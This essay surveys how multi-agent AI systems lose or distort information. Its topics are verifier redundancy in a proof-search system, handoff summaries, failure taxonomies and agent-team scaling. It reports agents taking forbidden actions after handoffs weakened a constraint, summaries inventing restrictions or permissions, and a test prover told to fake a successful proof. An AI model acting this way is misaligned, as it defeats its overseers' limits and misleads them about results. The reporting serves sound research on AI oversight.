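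Formally, this was a hierarchy in which the contractor and several levels of NASA all had to approve the launch, so one objection should have stopped it. But the objection became an approval before it reached the top. The formula for a hierarchy assumes that reviewers judge separately and that nobody changes their verdicts on the way. When a manager can press a reviewer to reconsider, an extra level of approval may add little protection.

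The model also treats the costs of the two errors as fixed, although politics can change them. Heimann's book *Acceptable Risks* (1997) compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines in the United States. Politicians press both agencies to avoid major accidents without holding up important advances. With the new AIDS drugs that Heimann studied, people could die if the agency rejected a useful treatment or accepted a dangerous one. Heimann (2005), in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, later described "cycles of failure" in which organisations can become trapped. In the model, such a cycle could arise if an accident makes false accepts seem worse and a long run of successes then makes delays seem worse.

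This reasoning explains what an agency gives up when it changes its structure, but it cannot show that a different structure would have saved Challenger, because nobody knows the error rates of NASA's reviewers and one launch cannot reveal them. The theory also includes little about reviewers' motives. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work for taking agencies' behaviour as given, which leaves out, for instance, a reviewer who makes less effort because others will check the same thing. Sah and Stiglitz address part of this problem by showing that reviewers have no reason to vote against their own judgement if they share the organisation's aims, approve most good projects and reject most bad ones. Their proof doesn't cover how hard the reviewers work to form that judgement.

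If work goes ahead unless someone objects, a checker that returns no verdict has the same effect as one that approves. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the silence of safety staff had undermined oversight while NASA tolerated problems with the foam. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection seems safer, but it can leave a group unable to approve anything.

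### Three checkers that had to agree

This happened to VIVA LA VIDA, a system that Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built to search for proofs of unsolved mathematical problems. They gave it a problem in which Alice and Bob exchange bits so that Bob can learn a message from Alice, while an adversary erases some of the bits sent in both directions. The system had to find the largest share of erased bits that a code can withstand. Earlier work had found a code that withstands the loss of 3/5 of the bits and had proved that none can withstand the loss of 2/3, but the exact limit was unknown. The agents wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so Lean could not check them.

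A prover agent wrote each attempt, and a coordinator decided only whether the prover had claimed a complete proof. If it had, the attempt went to three checkers, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the system would accept the proof only if all three approved. The researchers ran the system three times, each with a different one of these models as the prover. Together, the runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The provers made 37 attempts and claimed a full proof in 12, ten by Gemini and two by Claude.

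The system rejected all 12, but ten of the 36 verdicts, all from Claude as a checker, were not judgements of the mathematics. In eight cases the program could not find a readable verdict in Claude's output, and in two the call to the model failed. The program recorded all ten failures as rejections. Since acceptance required three approvals, the checkers could not have accepted any proof in ten of the 12 events, however good it was. The runs finished normally and no warning reached the operators.

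In one of these events, the Gemini prover claimed that the limit was exactly 3/5. GPT and Gemini read the proof and rejected it, while the call to Claude failed. The stored record shows three rejections, the same as if all three models had found the proof wrong.

The failures changed none of the 12 outcomes, because GPT-5.4 rejected every attempt on its merits, but they would have mattered if one of the proofs had been correct. Rejections alone don't show whether the checkers can accept a correct proof. The researchers could have tested this before starting by submitting a sound proof of a known theorem several times.

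Another safeguard in the same system failed without a warning. The designers set a limit of five levels on chains of agents calling other agents. The limit held in the GPT run, but the Claude run reached eight levels and the Gemini run reached 108.

### One model approved what another rejected

In three of the 12 events, Gemini approved a proof that GPT rejected. Each proof claimed that the limit was 2/3, and Gemini called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". Xu and colleagues note that a system with Gemini as its only checker would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. They conclude that using different models as critics provided essential protection. A majority rule would also have rejected all three proofs, so this protection did not require unanimity.

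The evidence that using different models helps is weak. GPT rejected all 12 attempts, as would a checker that rejects everything. None of the attempts was known to be correct, so the study cannot show whether GPT would recognise a correct proof. No expert examined the three proofs on which the models disagreed.

Some of the protection may also have come from not letting a model grade its own work. Gemini was the prover in 10 of the 12 attempts, so in at least one of the three disputed cases it had approved a proof from its own run. Xu and colleagues did not compare this setup with repeated verdicts from one model, so they cannot separate the benefit of using a different model from that of getting a second opinion or using a checker that did not write the proof. They also studied only one problem, and 12 attempts are too few for a useful estimate of any error rate.

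### When a checker returns nothing

A checker abstains when it returns no judgement, either because of a technical failure or because it cannot decide. In the earlier example, a rejection divides the odds that a piece is right by seven, while an abstention leaves them unchanged if it is unrelated to the quality of the work. Two approvals and an abstention therefore give odds of 36 to 1, or a 97.3% chance that the piece is right. If the program records the abstention as a rejection, the calculated chance falls to 83.7%.

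The system also needs a rule for when a checker is missing. Suppose it normally requires three approvals. If it accepts a piece of work with only the other two, it passes 9% of wrong work instead of the usual 2.7%. Automatically rejecting the piece avoids this, but discards it even if it is right. Calling the missing checker again, or replacing it with another model of similar quality, restores the normal error rates and requires only one more review. If that also fails, the system can hold the piece and alert a person.

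Occasional failures are harder to notice than the constant ones in VIVA LA VIDA. If each of the three checkers fails one time in ten and the program counts every failure as a rejection, a unanimity rule accepts 53% of correct work instead of 73%. An operator who sees only the final decisions might blame the producer for the difference.

Abstentions may also be more common on harder proofs. Xu and colleagues did not establish why Claude's verdicts were unreadable, but they suspect that the program had trouble parsing replies that contained a lot of reasoning. If harder proofs lead to longer replies, the checker's verdict will be missing most often on the proofs that most need checking. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and raising an error as soon as a combined verdict includes an abstention. They have not tested this, though it would have exposed the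 fault at the first of the ten events.

### Sending disagreements to someone else

A combining rule can leave some cases undecided. For example, it can accept a piece that all three checkers approve and send one that only two approve to a stronger checker or a person. Of the 100 pieces in the example, 23 would go to the person. If this person passes 95% of right work and 5% of wrong work, the system accepts 76.8 right pieces and 0.7 wrong ones. That is almost as much right work as a majority rule accepts, and about 99% of the accepted work is right, as under unanimity. Sending on the 11 pieces with a single approval would make less sense, because only about two of them are right.

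This calculation again assumes independent errors, and VIVA LA VIDA had no such step, so the study provides no evidence of how well it works. Looking for disagreement also misses some errors, because checkers can all agree on a wrong verdict, as Kohli's judges sometimes did. A person could also review a random sample of the unanimous approvals.

Whoever settles a disagreement needs to see the reasons on both sides, because a two-to-one vote doesn't show whether the dissenter found a fatal error or misread a definition. VIVA LA VIDA sent the checkers' reasons back to the prover and went on to the next attempt. Its three split verdicts would have been worth showing to a mathematician, because either Gemini had accepted a false proof or GPT had rejected a solution to an open problem. The officials who approved the Challenger launch could not weigh the engineers' reasons because nobody told them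 the engineers had objected.

### Rejections that became lemmas

A verdict can affect later work even after the system has acted on it. The three runs in VIVA LA VIDA shared a library of lemmas, which are smaller results that might help with a larger proof. After each attempt, one agent searched the proof and the checkers' reviews for results that were stated and proved there, and another decided whether to add them to the library. Later provers could search the library for relevant results.

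Every review in the study criticized an attempt that the system had just rejected. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 (26%) came from these reviews. One reads "Balancing p with 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The checker wrote this to point out an arithmetic error in a proof. The lemma's arithmetic is correct, but a prover that retrieves it gets it as an established fact about the problem, with no sign that it was correcting a faulty argument. Another lemma states only that a number between 3/5 and 4/5 is greater than 3/5, which is true but useless.

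The extracting agent's rule of keeping only what the text proves worked well on proofs. The library also held eight attempts from an early test in which the researchers had told the prover to invent an argument and claim success. The agent took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The rule worked badly on reviews, where a statement may hold only under an assumption that the reviewer is about to refute.

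Provers did receive these lemmas. The library gave 1,469 answers during the three runs, and 174 of them cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Of those 174, 168 went to the GPT run, which never sent an attempt to the checkers and so had no reviews of its own. Its provers were using remarks about other runs' proofs without being told that the remarks came from rejections.

Whether this did any harm is unknown. The 26% measures where lemmas came from, not how many were false, and the other 69 also came from attempts that never received all three approvals. Measuring any harm would require repeating the runs without the lemmas from reviews and comparing the resulting proofs.

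Xu and colleagues suggest several untested remedies. The simplest is to take no lemmas from reviews, but this would also lose any useful mathematics the reviews contain. The system could instead label each lemma with its origin, such as "established while refuting" a particular attempt, and show the label to any prover that retrieves it. A filter could remove statements that are true but useless. When the checkers reject an attempt, the system could mark every lemma from that attempt and its reviews as provisional. VIVA LA VIDA already stored the links between attempts, reviews and lemmas needed to do this, but did not use them when adding to the library.

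## Passing information between agents that each see only part

VIVA LA VIDA's provers received remarks that checkers had written while rejecting a proof, with no indication of their source. Any handoff, in which one agent continues another's work from a written account, can lose information this way. The sender has the instructions, the tool results and its own conclusions in context, and writes down what seems important. The receiver usually reads only that text and fills the gaps with assumptions. If the sender leaves out something the task depends on, neither agent notices, because the detail never seemed important to the sender and an incomplete summary can read as smoothly as a complete one.

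A message can also be accurate but useless. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Neither can tell whether the two match, so each estimates a 50% chance that they do. If the agents share only these estimates, they stay at 50% no matter how many messages they exchange. If either agent names its connector, the other can tell whether the two match.

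Agents can easily leave failures out of the messages they send each other. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares single agents that search the web with coordinators that delegate the searching to another agent and see only its final reply. Single agents correctly answered about 73% of the questions for which a website refused access, compared with 52% to 54% under delegation. Websites refused access more often under delegation, so the affected questions may have differed in difficulty. But a coordinator can plan a way around a blocked page only if the searching agent mentions it.

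### Why a later agent cannot restore what a summary dropped

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains this loss with a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the sender's context and M a message that the sender writes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. If the receiver sees only M, then

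I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

If each later agent writes its summary only from the previous summary, the information about Y cannot increase at any handoff.

Suppose the answer depends on whether a contract allows subletting, and both possibilities are equally likely. The first agent reads the contract, which settles the question, so its context holds one bit of information about the answer. If its summary omits the subletting clause, later agents that see only the summary have zero bits and will be right half the time, however capable they are and however many of them consult each other. An agent that can open the contract can still find the answer.

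Redundancy can make information more likely to survive a series of handoffs. If a constraint, such as an instruction not to contact a customer, has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, and no agent can recover it once it is lost, it has a 77% chance (0.95^5) of surviving five. If each receiver instead gets the constraint by two routes that each lose it independently 5% of the time, the chance that both lose it is 0.05², or 0.25%. The constraint then has a 99.75% chance of surviving each handoff and a 98.8% chance of surviving all five.

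| Arrangement | Constraint survives five handoffs |
|---|---|
| One summary at each handoff | 77% |
| Two copies of the same summary | 77% |
| Two routes that usually lose it together | 81% |
| Last summary written from the original record | 95% |
| Two independent routes at each handoff | 98.8% |

A copy doesn't help because it has the same omissions as the original. Two agents that summarise the same material separately may not help much either, if they run on the same model and consider the same details unimportant. The 81% figure holds if a shared cause removes the constraint from both summaries at 4% of handoffs. Going back to the original record helps because the final reader then depends on one summary instead of five.

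### Notes written from notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) tested this last remedy on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left the next one a note of at most 300 characters. The layout changed every round, so only the rules were worth passing on, and they all fit in one note. Every model scored at least 4.6 points out of 5 when given such a note written by the game's designer.

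All six models learned less in the chain. In the last four rounds, gpt-6.1-sol reached the goal 74% of the time with its own memory and 57% of the time in the chain. To find the cause, Yibo Liu changed what the agents could read. These are gpt-6.1-sol's average scores on the ten games where it had lost the most:

| What the next round starts from | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
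| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own memory | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused none of the loss, while writing notes from notes caused 70% of it. This figure may be too high, because Yibo Liu chose the games for their large losses and some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 games, notes based on the full record recovered about 61% of the loss.

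The senders had often not worked out the rule they needed to pass on. A single round gave them a few puzzling observations that made sense only alongside those from other rounds, and the senders left these out. A fact stated correctly in one note was also stated correctly in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Asking the senders to list confirmed, excluded and open points made little difference. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because this left room for raw observations.

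Agents can also pass on the work itself. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professions. Each model made a change, such as splitting a ledger by category, and then reversed it in a new session, so a perfect editor would have restored the original. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had lost or damaged 25% of the content on average, equivalent to preserving about 98.6% at each edit. In each session the model had only the current document, so it had no way to distinguish damaged lines from original ones. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved. Newer models have since replaced all three of the best models and may do better.

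### Long contexts and many turns

Giving every agent the full record would avoid these losses, but models use long and gradually growing contexts less well than the data-processing inequality allows. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. The average score of 15 models fell from 90% to 65%. The models guessed at missing details, proposed solutions too early and then relied on them even when later turns contradicted them.

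Training can reduce this weakness, and in *Found in Conversation* (2026) it closed 75% to 100% of the gap on mathematics problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found a drop in performance in systems that look up documents, though at least one model lost almost none. The cause is disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to misunderstanding what the user wants, not a lack of ability, and puts a second agent between the user and the model to restate the request explicitly.

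Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that four open models searching the web often gave up, or offered an answer they doubted, long before their context was full. They did this even on questions they answered correctly in most other attempts. It became more common as failed searches accumulated in the context, and telling two of the models to keep searching hardly changed it.

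A fresh context can therefore be worth the loss at a handoff. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. In their example, each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, and the error rate grows from about 1% at the first step to 19% at the hundredth. Each handoff to a new agent fails about 2% of the time. Their formulas then give these chances of finishing without an error:

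| Steps | One agent throughout | A new agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these values as an illustration. They also measured both penalties for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that five-step agents would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The five-step agents did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. Anchan and Sen did not test shorter tasks, where the single agent should do better. The theorem that favours a single agent still holds, but it assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its whole context.

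### Requirements that turn into advice

A summary can mention a constraint and still weaken it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reviewer who finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff summary describes the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

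Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of which had weakened a constraint like this, and ran each twice. The receiving agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the handoff also included four facts: that work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what to do meanwhile. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero, but adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%. The receiving agents had been told not to treat mere warnings as obstacles, so other agents might be more careful.

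Telling the receiver to check its authorisation also worked, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. But this didn't correct the handoff, so a later agent without that instruction could still act on it.

Summaries can also add rules that nobody set. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of handoff summaries and an invented permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. They read only summaries that a program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. An invented permission is usually more dangerous, but an invented restriction can stop work for no reason.

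### Four ways to say it again

Designers can add redundancy to communication by repeating a message, asking the receiver to read it back, sending reasons and sources with it, or keeping a shared record. The overhead figures below are rough estimates for a 300-token handoff.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Extra context and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the message | Lost messages and overlooked passages | Anything the sender left out | 300 tokens, no waiting |
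| Read-back | Misunderstandings | Facts the sender doesn't know or has forgotten | About 300 tokens and one exchange of messages |
| Reasons and sources | Unsupported claims and weakened constraints | Evidence that nobody cites or opens | A few hundred tokens, plus time to open a source |
| Shared record | Omissions from summaries | Entries that nobody looks up | Little until an agent searches it, then a tool call and the text it returns |

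One agent has to write each message and another has to read it, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates takes roughly twice the computation of writing alone. Restating everything so far at every turn adds to this. If an instruction arrives in five pieces, restating at every turn sends 15 pieces in total, whereas restating once at the end sends 10. A single restatement may be enough, since *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found that consolidating the conversation closed the whole gap for some retrieval methods.

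In a read-back, the receiver restates the task in its own words and the sender corrects any mistakes. The reviewer in the security example would probably have objected to a read-back of "approval is missing, so I will send the document and get it afterwards". Read-back only works if the sender is still running and has the relevant context, which is often untrue when an agent hands over because its context is full. Read-back would not have helped much in Yibo Liu's games, because the senders did not know the missing rules.

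When agents include their reasons and sources in a message, they give it provenance, a record of where its contents came from and what earlier agents decided about them. The receiver can then check a supposed permission against the original policy and tell whether a statement is an observation, a guess or part of a rejected proof.

A shared record protects against the widest range of omissions, because it lets an agent go back to the source. Yibo Liu recommends storing the full record separately, where it takes up no context, and letting each agent consult it when writing a summary. However, rereading the full record each round requires more reading. Over eight rounds, writers who reread everything read 36 rounds' worth of records in total, compared with eight for writers in the ordinary chain.

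### When to prune

Removing redundant messages may improve accuracy as well as reduce costs. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid one fact, such as the secret code of a river, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or above when the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, but fell to between 11% and 21% when it was similar statements about other codes. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same river a different code.

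Yinuo Liu's retrieval test used models with at most 3 billion parameters. If its result also holds for larger models, three versions of a delivery date could do more harm than a long, irrelevant log. The test did not include exact repetitions of the right fact, so it supports removing outdated and conflicting versions, but not necessarily every repeated message.

Xia and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. One of their methods kept only the results of the last three turns and summarised the rest when the context grew long. This raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, from 35% to 48%. The model made 47 tool calls per question instead of 22, so part of the gain came from searching longer.

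Pruning can also remove something the agent needs. Pai and Xian's MD5 calculation collapsed when they left out the model's own earlier reasoning. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the system shortened the context. This is weak evidence, because the paper used older models and its forecasts contradict its own data. At the stated accuracy of 61% per step, an agent would complete eight steps 2% of the time, not 42%. Still, it seems wise to move old material into storage instead of deleting it, so that an agent can retrieve it.

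### The coordinated attack problem

An agent may also need to know that its message arrived. In the coordinated attack problem, two armies on opposite sides of an enemy can win only if they attack together, and their generals communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes attacking at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that the other agrees. The other sends a confirmation, but can't tell whether it arrived, and so waits for a confirmation of the confirmation. Computer scientists have proved that no finite number of messages can make agreement certain.

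To see why, suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that the armies attack together or not at all. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or one army might attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until none remain, which would mean the generals attack without having communicated.

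Sending more copies of a message can still make failure unlikely. If each messenger independently gets through 90% of the time, three messengers will all fail only once in 1,000 attempts. Copies help here because information is lost in transit, not when the sender writes the message.

When a coordinator asks an agent to edit a file and gets no reply, the agent may never have received the request, or it may already be working. If the coordinator gives the file to another agent, the two may overwrite each other's changes. To prevent this, the system can set a deadline, such as three o'clock, and block the first agent's changes after that. The coordinator can then safely reassign the work.

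Designers also need to choose a safe default for when no confirmation arrives, based on the mistake they most want to avoid. For a payment, the default should usually be not to pay. Each request should carry a unique number so that resending it doesn't cause a second payment.

### How groups of agents fail in practice

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Human experts closely read 150 traces (records of runs) and developed 14 types of failure from them. The paper's conference version reports that annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The full dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven systems. Cemri and colleagues also built an AI annotator, which matched expert labels with 94%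 accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

| Category | Examples | Share of labels | Share in an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 32.4% | 36.9% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result badly | 23.5% | 21.3% |

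The earlier shares come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One trace can have several labels, so misalignment did not necessarily cause a third of the failed runs. The misalignment category also leaves out some losses of information, such as a lost conversation history, which counts as a design failure.

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix two of the systems, both running on GPT-4o. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a news summary of the work, reports that AG2's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 84.3% to 89% with better prompts and to 88.8% with a new division of roles. ChatDev's score on programming problems rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with better prompts and to 91.5% with a new structure. These gains are modest, so knowing the type of failure evidently doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

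A later use of MAST shows how hard its labels are to interpret. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied it to 310 traces of an agent that diagnosed computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 types of failure with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 with gpt-oss-120b. The post calls incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but also lists it among the problems from which agents can recover. A label shows that a problem occurred but doesn't establish that it caused the run to fail. *Ask Your Advisor*, which used MAST on more than 1,600 failed runs, explicitly avoids treating the labels as causes.

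People also disagree about what went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses different categories, three annotators chose exactly the same ones in only 52% of 536 cases. Identifying the faulty step is even harder. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators blamed only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them blamed.

MAST came from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace, so it fits other groups of agents less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with private information and finds that some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise there. Other failures do. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

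## Who sees whose work: independent agents, discussion and coordinators

An agent can get another agent's information only by seeing some of its work, but it then also sees the other agent's mistakes and may copy them. Designers choose how much of each other's work agents see, and most groups use one of four arrangements.

### Four arrangements and the path of an error

Suppose four agents assess whether a company is worth buying. One of them reads a table in thousands as if it were in millions, so its revenue figure is a thousand times too large.

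If the agents work independently, no other agent sees the wrong revenue figure before a program merges the results. A vote can remove the error if all four agents looked up the revenue. If each agent had a different part of the job, there is no second figure to compare, and the error ends up in the report.

In a discussion, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own. One may notice that the revenue figure is implausible. But another may use the figure in its own argument, and a third agent then mistakes the two answers for independent sources.

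With a coordinator, the workers report to one agent and don't see each other's results. The coordinator can compare the revenue one worker found with the profit another found, and send the first worker back to the table if the two don't fit. But if the coordinator wrongly tells the workers that all the accounts are in millions, they all start from the same error.

In a mixed arrangement, workers talk to each other and also report to a coordinator. Colleagues or the coordinator may catch an error, but it can also spread between workers and to the coordinator. For example, a worker may copy a wrong revenue figure from a colleague, and the coordinator may then take the repeated figure as confirmation.

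### Four arrangements on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Google and MIT, December 2025) compared all four arrangements with a single agent. The expanded 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every system the same instructions, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A group's members had to share that budget, so the single agent could take more steps than any one of them.

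| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

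Groups gained most on financial analysis, which is easy to divide. To assess a merger, one worker read the news and regulatory announcements, another read the company's filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. The coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of steps before it had covered enough.

Crafting in Minecraft is sequential, because each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A coordinator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Discussion and the mixture did slightly better than the coordinator, at 33% and 35%, but still far worse than a single agent.

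Much of the loss comes from the fixed token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so it could use about 670 tokens per turn. Groups with a coordinator took 27.7 turns, which left about 170 tokens per turn, and mixtures took 44.3, which left about 110. Across all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

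The results for software repair and command-line work come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so single comparisons could be off by 20 percentage points. The budget was also tiny by current standards. A group that can use millions of tokens may be able to let its members talk without reducing their reasoning time.

Adding agents also eventually stopped improving results. In a test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and discussions among Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. Total token use kept rising with group size, and lower token use per agent doesn't show that the applications were better.

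### What 17.2 times as much error means

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents with a coordinator only 4.4 times. The factor was 7.8 for discussion and 5.1 for the mixture. Kim and colleagues define it as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in the records of the runs. It cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since the single agent already failed on about half of them. The main text gives no exact formula.

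They also define a simpler measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates reported beside the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 give similar values. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Groups with a coordinator failed 53.7% of the time, barely more often than single agents. The single-agent and coordinator rates match the averages of the four sets of tasks in the first version, so the two larger factors probably don't reflect the two sets added later.

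The independent agents in this study also never voted. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so any error went into the result. MAKER's agents were independent too, but its voting rule removed their errors before the next step. The factor of 17.2 is therefore evidence against merging work without a check, but only weak evidence about majority voting.

Coordinators did catch some kinds of error. The rate of failing to use a needed earlier fact was 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% for agents under a coordinator. Misread messages and conflicting assignments were most common in the mixture, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone. However, when Kim and colleagues used all their measurements together to predict success, the amplification factor by itself had no significant effect.

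### Which claims survived more data

The first version covered 180 configurations on four sets of tasks. Its formula for predicting success explained 52% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.524). With 260 configurations and six sets of tasks, the share explained fell to 37% (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination improve the predictions very little.

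The large gains on financial analysis and losses in Minecraft still hold because they were measured directly. The formula still picks the best arrangement for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. But it predicts success rates poorly on a set of tasks that was not used to fit it. The claim that communication does more damage when a task involves many tools no longer has statistically significant support.

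Kim and colleagues call capability saturation their most robust finding. By this they mean that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. In their formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which they convert to about 45%.

The statistical support for this is weaker than they suggest. The term that survived both of their corrections shows only that tasks one agent does well on are also easier for groups. The term that tests saturation, −0.236, did not survive either correction. The 0.040 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The two new sets of tasks provide better support, since the threshold predicted 15 of 16 cases correctly. Office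 work is an exception, since one agent scored 63% there and a discussion still raised the score to 66%.

The finding also comes from older models. The strongest in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025 and since replaced. An earlier comparison by Gao and colleagues, also from 2025, found that groups help less as models improve. If the threshold holds, newer models will have crossed it on many tasks where a group used to help. But the threshold applies only when the group and the single model have equal budgets. In Vals AI's test, GPT 6 Sol alone was already far above the threshold, and a team led by it did better still, but the team also cost more.

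### How a few visible answers can silence the rest

A group can lose most of its information even if every agent reasons correctly. This can happen when people decide in turn and see what others chose, and the result is called an information cascade. The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it separately the same year.

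Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each agent investigates it separately, reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, and announces a verdict that all later agents can see. The first two agents find that the claim is true and say so, but the third finds that it is false. Each earlier verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3, and the third agent's own finding divides them by 7/3. The odds are still 7 to 3 in favour of "true", so the third agent should agree with the others despite its own finding.

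The fourth agent can work out that the third would have said "true" whatever it found. The third verdict therefore carries no information, and the fourth agent and every agent after it are in the same position as the third. A hundred verdicts of "true" then reflect the findings of only two agents.

The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel, and the next two agents start afresh. (This assumes that an agent facing even odds trusts its own finding.) The group therefore settles on the right answer with probability

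0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%

and this doesn't improve as more agents join. Five agents that vote without seeing each other's verdicts are right 83.7% of the time, so an endless queue of agents is worth little more than five secret ballots. A secret vote among 21 agents is right 97.4% of the time.

The queue would do as well as the secret vote if each agent announced its own finding instead of its conclusion. The fourth agent could then see that one of the first three had found "false". Language models may do worse than the agents in this example, because they often share the same errors even before they communicate. Two matching verdicts are then weaker evidence than the third agent assumes.

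### Debate against plain voting

Discussions among agents usually start better than a queue because all the agents first answer separately. They then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own, often for several rounds. Du and colleagues introduced this method, multi-agent debate, in 2023 and reported that it made language models more factual and better at reasoning. In the same year, Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat a vote among repeated answers from one model, which takes less computation.

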